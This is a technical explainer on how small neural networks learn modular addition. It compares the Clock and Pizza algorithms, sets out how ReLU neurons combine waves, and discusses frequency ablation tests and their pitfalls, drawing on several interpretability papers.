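Heads 0 and 2 work this way. Each copies almost only waves of the frequency that also controls its attention weights, which is 35 for head 0 and 52 for head 2.

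Heads 1 and 3 amplify the embedding instead. When head 1 shifts attention weight towards a, head 3 shifts about the same amount towards b. Both copy nearly the same mixture of all five key frequencies, so the variation cancels when the network adds their outputs, and the sum is the waves for a plus the waves for b. Nanda and colleagues speculate that weight decay keeps W_E small, and that the network uses these two heads to compensate.

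On this account, attention forms products only at frequencies 35 and 52, so the products for 14, 41 and 42 must come from the hidden neurons.

The vector for the equals sign also reaches the hidden neurons, through a path that bypasses the heads. This vector is the same for every pair, so it carries no information about a or b, but it shifts each neuron's input by a fixed amount. That shift determines when ReLU switches the neuron on. Setting this path to zero raised the loss to 19.1, far above the 4.7 that a network would get by giving all 113 answers the same probability.

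### How a hidden neuron multiplies

ReLU can be split into two parts, ReLU(x) = x/2 + |x|/2. The x/2 part only passes on the waves that the neuron receives. The |x|/2 part creates new ones. With α = wa and β = wb, a neuron that receives a plain sum of two waves has the activation

ReLU(cos α + cos β) ≈ 0.41 + 0.50 cos α + 0.50 cos β + 0.27 cos(α + β) + 0.27 cos(α − β)

plus smaller waves. The activation contains the wave of the sum even though the neuron never received a product.

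He and colleagues tested how much the |x| part of ReLU matters by replacing the activation function in two-layer networks already trained with ReLU. Several replacements worked, but accuracy fell close to zero with x or x³, which have no part that is the same for x and −x.

One neuron also produces waves that the algorithm doesn't need, such as cos(α − β). Wang and colleagues proved that these cancel if there are enough neurons with suitable phases. In their construction, a neuron's input waves are cos(wa + φ) and cos(wb + ψ), and its output weight for candidate c is cos(wc + φ + ψ). The output shift is the sum of the two input shifts, which is a case of phase alignment. Averaged over all values of φ and ψ, the neuron's contribution to the logit for c is

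(4 / 3π²) cos(w(a + b − c))

or about 0.135 times the cosine in step 3. The wave in a + b survives because its shift, φ + ψ, matches the shift of the output weights. The other waves have different shifts, so they add to some logits in one neuron and subtract from them in another. This result relies on φ and ψ varying independently. If every neuron has φ = ψ, some dependence on a − b remains, as in the Pizza algorithm that Zhong and colleagues found.

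The neurons in Nanda and colleagues' network fit this picture, since 433 of the 512 are well described by a single frequency. When the researchers grouped these 433 neurons by frequency (frequency 14, for example, has 44), each group's output weights also contained only the sine and cosine of that frequency. The network therefore runs five nearly separate copies of the algorithm, one per frequency, and combines them only when it adds up the logits.

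### Whether attention or ReLU does the multiplying

Zhong and colleagues attribute the multiplication in the Clock algorithm to attention. In their description, the hidden neurons already receive cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)). Two papers from 2025 found little sign of this in trained networks.

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues fitted formulas to the inputs of hidden neurons' activation functions. They studied networks of one to four layers, with and without attention, under many training settings. In the first layer, the sum of a wave in a and a wave in b fitted nearly all the neurons well. They contrast this with the work of Nanda and colleagues, who had described neurons with products of waves.

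The two descriptions are compatible because Nanda and colleagues fitted the activations after ReLU. For a neuron that receives only cos α + cos β, a degree-two polynomial in the sines and cosines explains 98.6% of the variance in the activation. A good fit therefore can't show whether the products existed before ReLU.

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined the inputs to all neurons of one frequency together. If attention only adds the waves for a to the waves for b, these inputs vary in two directions, cos α + cos β and sin α + sin β, and form a filled disc. If attention had already added the angles, they would form a circle. The researchers found a disc, with two directions explaining more than 99% of the variance. The same was true of a network from Zhong and colleagues' collection of Clock examples. Some neurons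 in networks with trained attention also received a wave in a + b, so the paper describes attention as a weak nonlinearity. It concludes that the Clock algorithm, in the strict sense of angles added before the hidden neurons, does not arise in practice.

They trained their networks at p = 59, on 90% of the pairs and with very little weight decay. Nanda and colleagues' network had p = 113, 30% of the pairs and strong weight decay, so its two multiplying heads may be real but unusual. Even in that network, attention supplies products for only two of the five key frequencies. The later work changes the account of where step 2 happens but leaves steps 1, 3 and 4 in place.

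### Reading off the answer

The computation after the hidden neurons activate is linear. In step 3, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers for each candidate c, so the neuron-logit map W_L can store them as weights.

With 113 rows, W_L could have a rank of up to 113. The rank is the number of independent patterns needed to build its columns. Nanda and colleagues found that W_L is close to rank 10. Its ten patterns are a cosine and a sine for each key frequency:

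W_L ≈ Σ [cos(wc) uᵀ + sin(wc) vᵀ], summed over the five key frequencies

Each frequency has its own w, u and v. The error in this approximation is less than 0.55% of the size of W_L. The vectors u and v are read-out directions. Multiplying the activations by u and summing gives one number, which sets the height of the cosine wave across the 113 logits. Doing the same with v sets the height of the sine wave.

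For the algorithm to work, the reading from u must be proportional to cos(w(a + b)) and the reading from v to sin(w(a + b)). Both must therefore depend only on the sum, so the pairs (8, 0) and (4, 4) should give the same reading, as *Neel's Modular Arithmetic Model* explains. Nanda and colleagues computed all ten readings for every pair. The table shows how much of their variance the expected wave explains, along with the two largest coefficients in each cosine reading.

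| Frequency | Coefficient of cos(wa) cos(wb) | Coefficient of sin(wa) sin(wb) | Fit of the cosine reading | Fit of the sine reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 44.6 | −43.6 | 93.2% | 93.5% |
| 35 | 40.7 | −43.6 | 96.8% | 96.5% |
| 41 | 44.8 | −44.8 | 97.0% | 97.0% |
| 42 | 64.6 | −68.5 | 96.4% | 96.4% |
| 52 | 60.5 | −65.5 | 97.4% | 98.2% |

The addition formulas require the two coefficients in each row to be equal in size, with opposite signs for cosine and the same sign for sine. The measured coefficients nearly satisfy this. In the sine readings, the coefficients of sin(wa) cos(wb) and cos(wa) sin(wb) agree to every printed digit, but any network that treats its two inputs alike would show this, because swapping a and b turns one product into the other. The near match between the cosine coefficients is stronger evidence, because this symmetry does not force it.

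Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, gave similar results. Each had three or four key frequencies, mostly different from the main network's, and the fits ranged from 92.7% to 99.3%. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports the same algorithm in a recurrent network, which reads its inputs one at a time and has no attention heads.

### The unexplained remainder

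Nanda and colleagues fitted a weighted sum of five waves to the complete logits, which left 5% of the logits' variance unexplained. Most of that 5% arises before W_L. If we weight the ten readings by their size, the expected waves leave about 3.5% of the readings' combined variance unexplained. The error in W_L is negligible. Part of the rest probably comes from the side path around the hidden neurons, which contributes a little to the logits.

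The unequal coefficients explain very little of the gap. At frequency 52, the difference between 60.5 and 65.5 produces a wave in a − b with a height of 2.5, compared with 63 for the wave in a + b. The smaller wave accounts for less than 0.2% of the variance, but the fit leaves 2.6% unexplained. The rest must be in other waves, but Nanda and colleagues list only the two largest coefficients of each reading. ReLU is a likely source because it creates many smaller waves.

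When Nanda and colleagues replaced the logits with the fitted formula, the test loss fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, so the part of the logits that the formula leaves out doesn't improve the answers.

Nanda and colleagues explain the hidden layer less completely than the logits. No single frequency explains more than 85% of the variance in any of the other 79 neurons, and these neurons have no role in the algorithm they describe. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) also object that Nanda and colleagues describe the waves entering and leaving the hidden layer without explaining how the layer turns the input waves into the output waves. They explain this step for transformers that always give a and b equal attention, where the sum over neurons approximates an integral over the neurons' phases. Nanda and colleagues' network has trained attention,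 so this explanation doesn't directly cover the products that heads 0 and 2 pass to its neurons.

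## Other circuits built from the same frequencies

Two networks can have the same key frequencies and still combine the waves differently. Zhong and colleagues compared two one-layer transformers at p = 59. Model B had ordinary attention. Model A gave a and b equal attention for every pair, so its attention could add the waves for a to the waves for b but could not multiply them. Both models learned embeddings in which the numbers lie on circles, so both embeddings have a sparse spectrum. Model B behaved like the Clock algorithm, which adds the angles of a and b, but Model A did not. The researchers named Model A's method the Pizza algorithm, because it uses points inside the circle instead of points on its edge. (One sentence in their paper swaps the two labels.)

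### The Pizza algorithm

As before, let w = 2πk/p. For one frequency, the algorithm has four steps:

1. Turn a into the point (cos(wa), sin(wa)) and b into the point (cos(wb), sin(wb)), as in the Clock algorithm.
2. Average the two points. Their midpoint is

   cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

3. Double the midpoint's angle, using absolute values.
4. Compare the result with each candidate answer c. The logit is

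   |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c))

Step 2 needs only addition, which constant attention can do. The midpoint lies at half the required angle, or half a turn from that if the first cosine is negative. Doubling the angle gives w(a + b) in both cases, because two half turns make a full turn.

Step 3 relies on the fact that |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. The two never differ by more than 0.17. If the midpoint is (x, y), the network can therefore compute

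|x| − |y| ≈ |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b))

(|x + y| − |x − y|)/√2 ≈ |cos(w(a − b)/2)| sin(w(a + b))

Two ReLU neurons are enough for each absolute value, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

In the earlier example of 3 + 5 modulo 7 at frequency 2, the midpoint of the two points is (−0.14, −0.17). The formulas turn it into (−0.04, 0.20), which lies at about 100 degrees. This is closest to the right answer, 1, which is at 102.9 degrees. Its neighbours on the circle, 4 and 5, are at 51.4 and 154.3 degrees.

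Trained networks use more than four absolute values. In a network without attention, Zhong and colleagues found 44 hidden neurons associated with a single circle. When they moved a point once around that circle, the sum of the neurons' weighted outputs closely followed a wave that completed two cycles.

### Opposite points on the circle

The factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)| is the midpoint's distance from the centre of the circle. For 4 + 4 modulo 7, the two points coincide, so the factor is 1 and the right answer gets a logit of 1. For 3 + 5, which has the same answer, the factor is 0.22. If two numbers lie opposite each other, their midpoint is the centre, so it has no angle to double.

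When p is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close. At p = 59, the worst pairs have a factor of 0.027, so their logits are small. The formula still ranks the right answer first, but small errors elsewhere in the network can easily outweigh these logits.

Using several frequencies helps because numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. Zhong and colleagues tested this by circle isolation. They first replaced the embedding matrix with an approximation built from its two largest principal components, the directions in which the embeddings vary most. With the single circle this leaves, Model A answered 32.8% of pairs correctly, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular values of a − b. With six components, which make three circles, its accuracy was 91.4%. A footnote gives 99.7% for Model A's three main circles, without explanation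 of the difference. Model B answered every pair correctly with six components, and its accuracy with a single circle did not depend on a − b.

Model A also had three weaker circles, each at twice the frequency of a main one. On such a circle, the midpoint of a and b is

cos(w(a − b)) × (cos(w(a + b)), sin(w(a + b)))

where w still belongs to the main circle. This midpoint already has the angle w(a + b), so the network does not need to double it. The network reads it with a minus sign, which adds −cos(w(a − b)) cos(w(a + b − c)) to the logits. For opposite numbers cos(w(a − b)) is −1, so the weaker circle supports the right answer exactly where the main circle fails. In the finished Model A this made little difference, since removing all three weaker circles lowered accuracy only from 100% to 99.7%.

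### Telling Pizza from Clock

Zhong and colleagues proposed two scores to tell the Pizza and Clock algorithms apart. One of them, gradient symmetry, compares how a logit responds to small changes in the embeddings of a and b. It is the cosine similarity of the two gradients, averaged over 100 random choices of a, b and c. The gradients should match in the Pizza algorithm because it uses only the sum of the two embeddings, whereas the Clock algorithm multiplies them, so the gradient for a depends on b.

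Distance irrelevance uses only the logit of the correct answer. It is the standard deviation of this logit among pairs (a, b) with the same a − b, averaged over all values of a − b and divided by the logit's standard deviation over all pairs. In an exact Pizza, this logit depends only on a − b, so the score is 0.

| | Model A (Pizza) | Model B (Clock) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetry | 99.4% | 33.4% |
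| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |

An exact Clock would give every right answer the same logit, so its distance irrelevance would be zero divided by zero. Model B's score of 0.85 therefore measures how it deviates from the algorithm. The deviations depend little on a − b, which is also consistent with algorithms other than the Clock.

The researchers also compared Model A's logits with both formulas after isolating each of the three main circles. The Pizza formula explained 99.2% to 99.3% of the variance, and the Clock formula explained 75.4% to 75.6%. The formulas differ only by a factor between 0 and 1, so the Clock formula would explain about 80% of the variance even if a model implemented the Pizza algorithm perfectly. Its score here is therefore not evidence that Model A partly uses the Clock algorithm.

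### Attention strength and width

Zhong and colleagues tested when each algorithm appears by training transformers that blended constant and ordinary attention. The attention rate is the share of ordinary attention, from 0 in Model A to 1 in Model B. At a width of 128 (the length of the embedding vectors), low rates produced Pizzas and high rates produced Clocks, with a clear transition between them. Wider networks needed a higher attention rate to become Clocks. The researchers suggest that extra width helps the linear layers more than it helps attention, because each attention weight is still a single number.

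A network with ordinary attention can learn a Pizza instead of a Clock. *The Clock and the Pizza* reports one such network, found after several attempts, with a width of 1,024 and an attention rate of 1. Its gradient symmetry of 0.995 and distance irrelevance of 0.156 make it a Pizza by the paper's criteria. The paper also reports a Pizza-like pattern that appeared early in the training of a Clock and faded as training went on.

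These results cover only networks whose embeddings form nearly perfect circles. Such networks made up 34% of the successful one-layer runs and 6% to 12% of the successful runs with two to four layers. In some of the other networks, the embeddings lay along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and the researchers did not work out how those networks add.

### Gromov's two-layer solution

Attention is not necessary for an exact wave solution. Gromov wrote down weights for a two-layer network that squares each hidden neuron's input. Each neuron has one frequency, and its three lists of weights are

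cos(wa + φ), cos(wb + ψ) and cos(wc + φ + ψ)

These weights have the phase alignment described earlier, with random, independent shifts φ and ψ. Squaring the neuron's input and multiplying by its output weight gives nine waves in the logit for c:

| Angle, in units of w | Height | Remaining shift |
|---|---|---|
| a + b − c | 1/2 | 0 |
| 2a − c | 1/4 | φ − ψ |
| 2b − c | 1/4 | ψ − φ |
| a − b − c | 1/2 | −2ψ |
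| a − b + c | 1/2 | 2φ |
| a + b + c | 1/2 | 2φ + 2ψ |
| 2a + c | 1/4 | 3φ + ψ |
| 2b + c | 1/4 | φ + 3ψ |
| c | 1 | φ + ψ |

Only the first wave has the same shift in every neuron, and the other eight largely cancel. With one neuron per frequency, the first wave adds up to (p − 1)/4 when c is the right answer and −1/4 otherwise, so the network's output spikes at c = a + b.

The cancellation and the accuracy of the hand-built network both improve with more neurons. Trained networks reached perfect accuracy with fewer neurons, because training can adjust the shifts to cancel better than random ones. Gromov measured the gap between each trained neuron's output shift and the sum of its input shifts. The gaps clustered around zero, more tightly with the optimiser AdamW than with plain gradient descent. The hand-built weights also work with ReLU, but they need a wider network to reach 100% accuracy.

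### Adding up biased neurons

The network that He and colleagues studied uses the same input weights for a and b, so φ and ψ must be equal and the output shift should be 2φ. In their trained ReLU network at p = 23, the output shift was almost exactly double the input shift in every neuron.

For their theory they replaced ReLU with squaring. One neuron then adds to the logit for c an amount proportional to

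cos²(w(a − b)/2) × [cos(w(a + b − c)) + 2 cos(wc + 2φ) + cos(w(a + b + c) + 4φ)]

The first term in the brackets is the signal. The other two are noise that depends on the neuron's own shift. They cancel if the neurons of each frequency have phase symmetry, meaning that points placed on a circle at the angles 2φ average to the centre, and so do points at the angles 4φ. Three neurons with shifts of 0, 60 and 120 degrees satisfy both conditions. The table gives the value in brackets for 3 + 5 modulo 7 at frequency 2:

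| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ = 0° | **1.55** | −0.35 | −1.40 | 0.97 | 0.97 | −1.40 | −0.35 |
| φ = 60° | −0.27 | −0.39 | 0.44 | 0.20 | −0.53 | 0.04 | **0.51** |
| φ = 120° | −1.96 | **3.74** | 0.29 | −3.87 | 1.43 | 3.23 | −2.87 |
| Sum | −0.67 | **3.00** | −0.67 | −2.70 | 1.87 | 1.87 | −2.70 |

The three neurons give their highest scores to 0, 6 and 1 respectively, so only the third picks out the right answer, 1. The sum of their scores is still highest for 1, and it is exactly three times the Clock logits for this pair. He and colleagues call the method majority voting, although the network adds scores and does not count votes.

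Trained networks come close to phase symmetry if they have many neurons, because the shifts within each frequency spread almost evenly around the circle. If every frequency also has the same number of neurons, and all neurons are equally strong, the logit for c is proportional to

−1 + p/2 if c = a + b, + p/4 if c = 2a, + p/4 if c = 2b

with all sums taken modulo p. For 3 + 5 at p = 23, the right answer, 8, gets 10.5. The numbers 6 and 10, which are twice 3 and twice 5, get 4.75 each, and every other candidate gets −1. The right answer always leads, so the network can make its probability as close to 1 as it likes by scaling up the logits.

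The peaks at 2a and 2b come from the table of nine waves above. When φ = ψ, the waves in 2a − c and 2b − c have no remaining shift, so they survive along with the signal. They are also the source of the factor cos²(w(a − b)/2), because

½ cos(w(a + b − c)) + ¼ cos(w(2a − c)) + ¼ cos(w(2b − c)) = cos²(w(a − b)/2) cos(w(a + b − c))

The majority vote is therefore a Pizza with its factor squared. Gromov's independent shifts remove the factor, so the network produces Clock logits without adding angles before its hidden layer.

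The doubled shift also explains why some activation functions can replace ReLU after training and others cannot. He et al. got 100% accuracy with |x|, x², x⁴, x⁸, eˣ and log(1 + e²ˣ), but only 4.1% with x and 3.6% with x³, about the level of guessing among 23 answers. With an odd function, such as x³, a neuron produces only waves whose shifts are odd multiples of φ. These waves all cancel because none matches the output shift of 2φ. Functions with an even part, such as |x|, produce a wave with the matching shift.

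### Neurons as numerical integration

Yip and colleagues worked out the same cancellation for ReLU, in transformers with constant attention at p = 59. If a frequency had infinitely many neurons with evenly spread shifts, their sum would be the integral

∫ ReLU(cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c)), with φ running from −π to π

A real network has a finite number of neurons, and each acts like a rectangle under this curve. The neuron's shift sets the rectangle's position and height, and the size of the neuron's weights sets its width. Adding the rectangles approximates the integral, and multiplying the sum by |cos(w(a − b)/2)| gives the Pizza logits.

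In their main network, the rectangles came within 3% to 5% of the integral. The researchers also derived an upper limit on this error that they could compute from the weights without running the network on every pair. The limit was 48% to 70%, depending on the frequency, which is far above the actual error. But it holds for every pair, and computing it takes time proportional only to the number of weights.

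In 100 of 151 networks trained from different random seeds, every neuron had matching input and output frequencies. In 78 of those 100, the output shifts were close to double the input shifts at every key frequency.

Their main network also had a feature that seemed to contradict the Pizza account. The Clock formula explained 98% of the variance in its logits, and the Pizza formula explained only 86%. Yip and colleagues traced this to a second, weaker wave in most neurons, at twice the neuron's main frequency. It adds a multiple of −cos(w(a − b)) cos(w(a + b − c)) to the logits, the same correction that Zhong and colleagues found in Model A's weaker circles. The Pizza factor can be written as

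|cos(w(a − b)/2)| = 0.64 + 0.42 cos(w(a − b)) − 0.08 cos(2w(a − b)) + smaller terms

A correction of the right size cancels the second term. The factor then stays between 0.42 and 0.72 instead of falling to zero for opposite numbers. The Clock formula would then explain about 99% of the variance. When the researchers kept only the part of the logits from the |x|/2 half of ReLU, the Pizza formula explained 99% and the Clock formula 85%.

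Zhong and colleagues got the opposite result for the logits of Model A because of circle isolation. Before fitting the formulas, they removed the circles at twice the main frequency, which also removed the correction. A network with a Pizza mechanism can therefore produce Clock-like logits, so a good fit to the Clock formula does not show that the network adds angles.

### One algorithm or several

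McCracken and colleagues argue that all these networks carry out the same abstract algorithm, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. By this theorem, a number can be identified from its remainders after division by factors that share no common divisor greater than 1. For instance, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 after division by 7 and remainder 10 after division by 13. The numbers that share a remainder form a coset, and the answer is the one number in both cosets.

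A wave can pick out a coset if its frequency divides the modulus. At p = 66, a wave of frequency 11 repeats every six steps, so a neuron with this frequency responds equally to 0, 6, 12 and so on. At p = 67, moving six steps shifts the same wave by 1/67 of a turn, so the neuron responds almost equally to 0, 6 and 12, and its response fades further along the series. McCracken and colleagues call such a series an approximate coset. In their account, the neurons of each frequency respond strongly to an approximate coset that contains the right answer. A few frequencies together single out the answer, because few other numbers are close to it at every frequency.

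Their evidence comes from waves they fitted to hidden neurons. Across a wide range of training settings, they could replace the neurons with these waves and keep perfect test accuracy. At p = 66, every type of network also tended to learn frequencies that give exact cosets.

The claim is broad, partly because the definition of an approximate coset sets no useful limit on the length of the series, so a series can include every number. Any neuron that responds to a single wave is active on one or more such series, so the account follows almost directly from the finding that neurons have single frequencies. The account is also compatible with different mechanisms. McCracken and colleagues compare Clocks and Pizzas to two programs that carry out the same search with different data structures.

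In a later paper from the same group, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues make the stronger claim that Clock and Pizza networks also have the same mechanism, because the inputs to the hidden neurons form a disc in both. They proved that if each neuron receives one wave in a plus one wave in b, the disc arises when φ = ψ in every neuron. If the shifts are independent, the inputs vary in four directions and form a torus, a doughnut-shaped surface with one circle for a and another for b. The inputs don't form the single circle of the Clock algorithm in either case.

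They then trained several hundred networks and recorded which pair (a, b) activated each neuron most. With both constant and ordinary attention, these pairs lay close to a = b, as they should if φ = ψ. On a statistical distance where 0 means identical, the distributions of these pairs for the two kinds of attention were about 0.02 to 0.03 apart. Both were 0.17 to 0.21 away from the distribution for a network that has no attention and places the embeddings of a and b side by side instead of adding them. That network formed a torus, and its logits barely depended on a − b.

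The paper's other measurements show a larger difference. When gradient symmetry was recomputed using every combination of a, b and c instead of a random 100, the same kind of distance between constant and ordinary attention was 0.77, which the paper's table labels a very strong difference. For distance irrelevance, it was 0.21. Individual networks of the two kinds overlapped on both scores, so neither score classifies every network correctly. The paper nevertheless concludes that the two kinds are very close on all its measures. The results better fit a difference of degree, in which ordinary attention moves some neurons away from φ = ψ but rarely replaces the disc.

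Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Zhong and colleagues define a Pizza by how its logits depend on a − b, rather than by the circuit that produces them, while Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues look at the inputs to the hidden neurons. Trained networks include both Pizzas and Clocks under the first definition, but nearly all the networks with attention that Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues examined are Pizzas under the second. Later work has not settled on either view. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026), a study of modular multiplication, describes Clock and Pizza as separate algorithms but also cites the approximate Chinese remainder theorem as a framework that unifies them.

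## Testing whether the peaks in the spectrum do the work

A peak in a spectrum shows that a wave is present, but not that the network's answers depend on it. Later layers may not use the wave, or it may be left over from an earlier stage of training. To find out, researchers run an ablation, in which they remove the wave and check whether the network still answers correctly.

### How to remove a frequency

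Nanda and colleagues removed frequencies from the logits of their transformer, in five steps:

1. Run the network on all 12,769 pairs. For each candidate answer c, the logits form a 113 × 113 table over a and b.
2. Apply the two-dimensional Fourier transform to each table.
3. Set the chosen components to zero.
4. Transform back to get the altered logits.
5. Apply softmax and compute the loss on the unseen pairs.

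Removing one frequency tests whether the network needs it, while removing everything except the key frequencies tests whether they are enough. A network with two independent ways of adding could lose either one and still add, because the other would be enough.

The loss is more sensitive than accuracy to removing a frequency. For example, suppose p = 7 and a network's logit for each candidate c is the sum of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/7) over all three frequencies k. The correct answer has a logit of 3, and every other candidate has −0.5. Removing frequency 2 lowers the correct answer's logit to 2 and raises the highest incorrect logits to 0.40. Accuracy stays at 100%, but the loss rises from 0.17 to 0.53.

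### Results for the transformer

Guessing among the 113 answers gives a loss of ln 113, or 4.73. The table compares the original transformer with several altered versions.

| Change | Test loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.41 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace 433 neurons with their fitted polynomials | 2.48 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the ten read-out directions | 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the logits | 7.24 × 10⁻⁸ |
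| Keep only the waves in a + b in the neurons | 5.54 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Remove the ten read-out directions | 5.27 |

Nanda and colleagues found that removing any one of the five key frequencies from the logits raised the loss significantly, while removing any of the other 51 did no harm. When they kept only the key frequencies, deleting all but 40 of the 12,769 components, the loss fell by 70%. The count of 40 is consistent with eight components per key frequency, made up of four products of a wave in input a with a wave in input b, plus a sine and a cosine in each input alone.

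The read-out directions are the ten directions in the neurons' activations that W_L turns into waves across the logits. Keeping only the part of the activations along these directions halved the loss. Removing that part made the network worse than guessing, because the remaining logits still vary and some wrong answers get higher logits than the right one. Random variation with a standard deviation of about 1 would be enough to raise the loss from 4.73 to 5.27.

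The four networks trained from other random starting weights gave the same pattern:

| Seed | Original test loss | Key frequencies removed | Only key frequencies kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.07 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.5 | 5.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 2 | 2.10 × 10⁻⁷ | 11 | 6.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 2.05 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.7 | 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 4 | 2.33 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.8 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ |

### Why deleting the rest can improve a network

When a network is almost always right, its loss on a pair is close to the sum of e^(−m) over the wrong answers, where m is the margin by which the right answer's logit beats the wrong one's. Suppose that leftover components add 1 to the margins for half of the pairs and subtract 1 for the other half. The average margin stays the same, but the average loss is multiplied by (e + 1/e)/2, or about 1.54, because the loss rises more on the pairs whose margins shrink than it falls on the others. Deleting the leftover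 components removes this increase.

A loss of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ corresponds to margins of about 20. Random fluctuations of about 1.5 in these margins would explain the whole threefold improvement. They could come from the many small waves that ReLU creates, or from traces of memorised training pairs that weight decay has not yet erased.

The improvement is tiny in absolute terms, and accuracy was already 100%. Removing the side path around the hidden neurons raised the loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 9.1 × 10⁻⁷. That change is larger than any of the improvements, yet Nanda and colleagues still treat the path as negligible. The important comparison is between losses near 10⁻⁷ and losses above 4.73.

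### Removing frequencies one after another

The recurrent network in *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*, also trained at p = 113, has six strong frequencies: 6, 15, 20, 29, 47 and 54. Removing any one of them left accuracy between 99.4% and 100%. Removing them cumulatively lowered accuracy much more.

For comparison, the last column of the table gives the margin between the right answer and the highest-scoring wrong answer in an idealised case, where the remaining frequencies are exact waves of height 1.

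| Removed so far | Accuracy | Idealised margin |
|---|---|---|
| 47 | 100% | 1.16 |
| 47, 29 | 100% | 0.97 |
| 47, 29, 54 | 87.3% | 0.84 |
| 47, 29, 54, 6 | 28.3% | 0.04 |
| 47, 29, 54, 6, 15 | 6.2% | 0.002 |
| All six | 0.885% | 0 |

If the waves were exact, one frequency would be enough for perfect accuracy, because the margin would still be positive, but in the trained network small errors overwhelm the thin margins. With only frequency 20 left, the network is right about seven times as often as by guessing, which suggests that it can narrow the answer down to a group of candidates but not identify the right one. The final accuracy of 0.885% is exactly 1/113, the rate expected from guessing.

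This result is consistent with the transformer result, where removing a single key frequency raised the loss, because a network can lose part of its margin on every pair without changing any of its answers. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* reports only accuracy, so it can't show how much each frequency contributes while the others are present.

The effect of removing a frequency also depends on which weight matrix it is removed from. The paper splits the network's last weight matrix into its strongest independent patterns and finds twelve, in six pairs, with one dominant frequency per pair, so deleting a pair removes one frequency cleanly. In the earlier matrices, the patterns mix frequencies. The strongest pattern in the embedding contains both frequencies 47 and 29. Deleting one frequency there also weakened others and lowered accuracy for reasons unrelated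 to the targeted frequency. Removing frequencies at the output avoids this problem, but it only tests which waves the answers contain, not how earlier layers produced them.

### Comparison with random frequencies

If a network uses most of the available frequencies, removing any large set of them will hurt it. This is why *Grokking Can Be Steered* uses randomly chosen frequencies as a control. These are the test accuracies for its ordinary networks, which have 15 frequencies available at p = 31:

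| Number of frequencies | Keep strongest | Keep random | Remove strongest | Remove random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23% | 10% | 83% | 94% |
| 4 | 57% | 21% | 44% | 83% |
| 6 | 86% | 40% | 19% | 62% |
| 8 | 97% | 58% | 6% | 44% |
| 12 | 100% | 90% | 2% | 13% |

Removing the eight strongest frequencies cut accuracy to 6%, while removing eight random ones cut it to 44%. Since even random removal causes a large drop, the difference between the two figures is the evidence that the strongest frequencies matter more. In networks trained with a modified rule that gives every neuron's gradient the same size, accuracy fell to 23% without the eight strongest frequencies and to 50% without eight random ones. Those networks also depended on their strongest frequencies, but the dependence was spread over more of them.

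Another check in the paper is weaker than it looks, because a lookup table would also pass it. The paper fits a sum of the waves cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p) to the logits on the training pairs. The fitted formula then classifies every unseen pair correctly, although the waves explain only 57% of the variance in the logits. A lookup table gives the right answer a high score on the training pairs, and the only pattern in a + b − c that reproduces these scores is a peak at c = a + b. The formula extends that peak to the unseen pairs, whatever logits the network gives them.

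### How a lookup table can pass

*Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation-Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers* (2026) shows the same problem for frequency removal, using a lookup table at p = 113. The table outputs the right answer for 3,830 training pairs and zeros for the other 8,939 pairs. After a filter removes everything except the constant and the Fourier components that depend on a + b, the table is correct on all 12,769 pairs.

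The filter replaces each output with the average over the 113 pairs that have the same sum. About 34 of these are training pairs, and they all have the same right answer, so the average peaks at that answer. The filter gives the unseen pairs the same average, so their outputs also peak at the right answer even though the table itself has not generalised.

In a variant of the table, the stored scores are rescaled so that each answer has the same total weight. A single frequency and the constant are then enough, because the filtered logit for c is

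(1 + 2 cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)) / p

This is highest at the right answer for every k from 1 to 56. A network can therefore reach 100% accuracy when only a handful of frequencies are kept, even if it has no circuit based on those frequencies.

The opposite test can mislead too. Removing the components that depend on a + b, but keeping the constant, gives the original table 0% accuracy on unseen pairs. The table's outputs for these pairs were zero, so subtracting the average leaves the right answer with the lowest score. The table still answers its training pairs correctly, so its accuracy over all pairs is 29.99%, the share of pairs in the training set.

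Three further measurements separate the transformer of Nanda and colleagues from such a table:

- Before any filtering, the transformer answers nearly all unseen pairs correctly.
- Removing its key frequencies also damages its answers on the training pairs, which is what excluded loss measures.
- Keeping only the key frequencies lowers its loss. If the transformer's output were a plain spike at the right answer, keeping five of the 56 frequencies would remove about 91% of its average margin, and the loss would rise steeply.

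Even a successful test doesn't show how the network combines its waves. The logits of a Pizza network contain the factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, with w = 2πk/p. Keeping only the components that depend on a + b replaces this factor with its average, about 0.64, and leaves ordinary Clock logits. The filter therefore removes the feature that distinguishes the two algorithms, along with the Pizza network's weak logits when a and b are on opposite sides of the circle.

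### Visible peaks that contribute little

The embedding of Nanda and colleagues' transformer, for example, has six peaks, but removing any frequency outside the five key ones from the logits did not hurt performance. Anyone who inferred the circuit from the embedding alone would wrongly include the sixth frequency.

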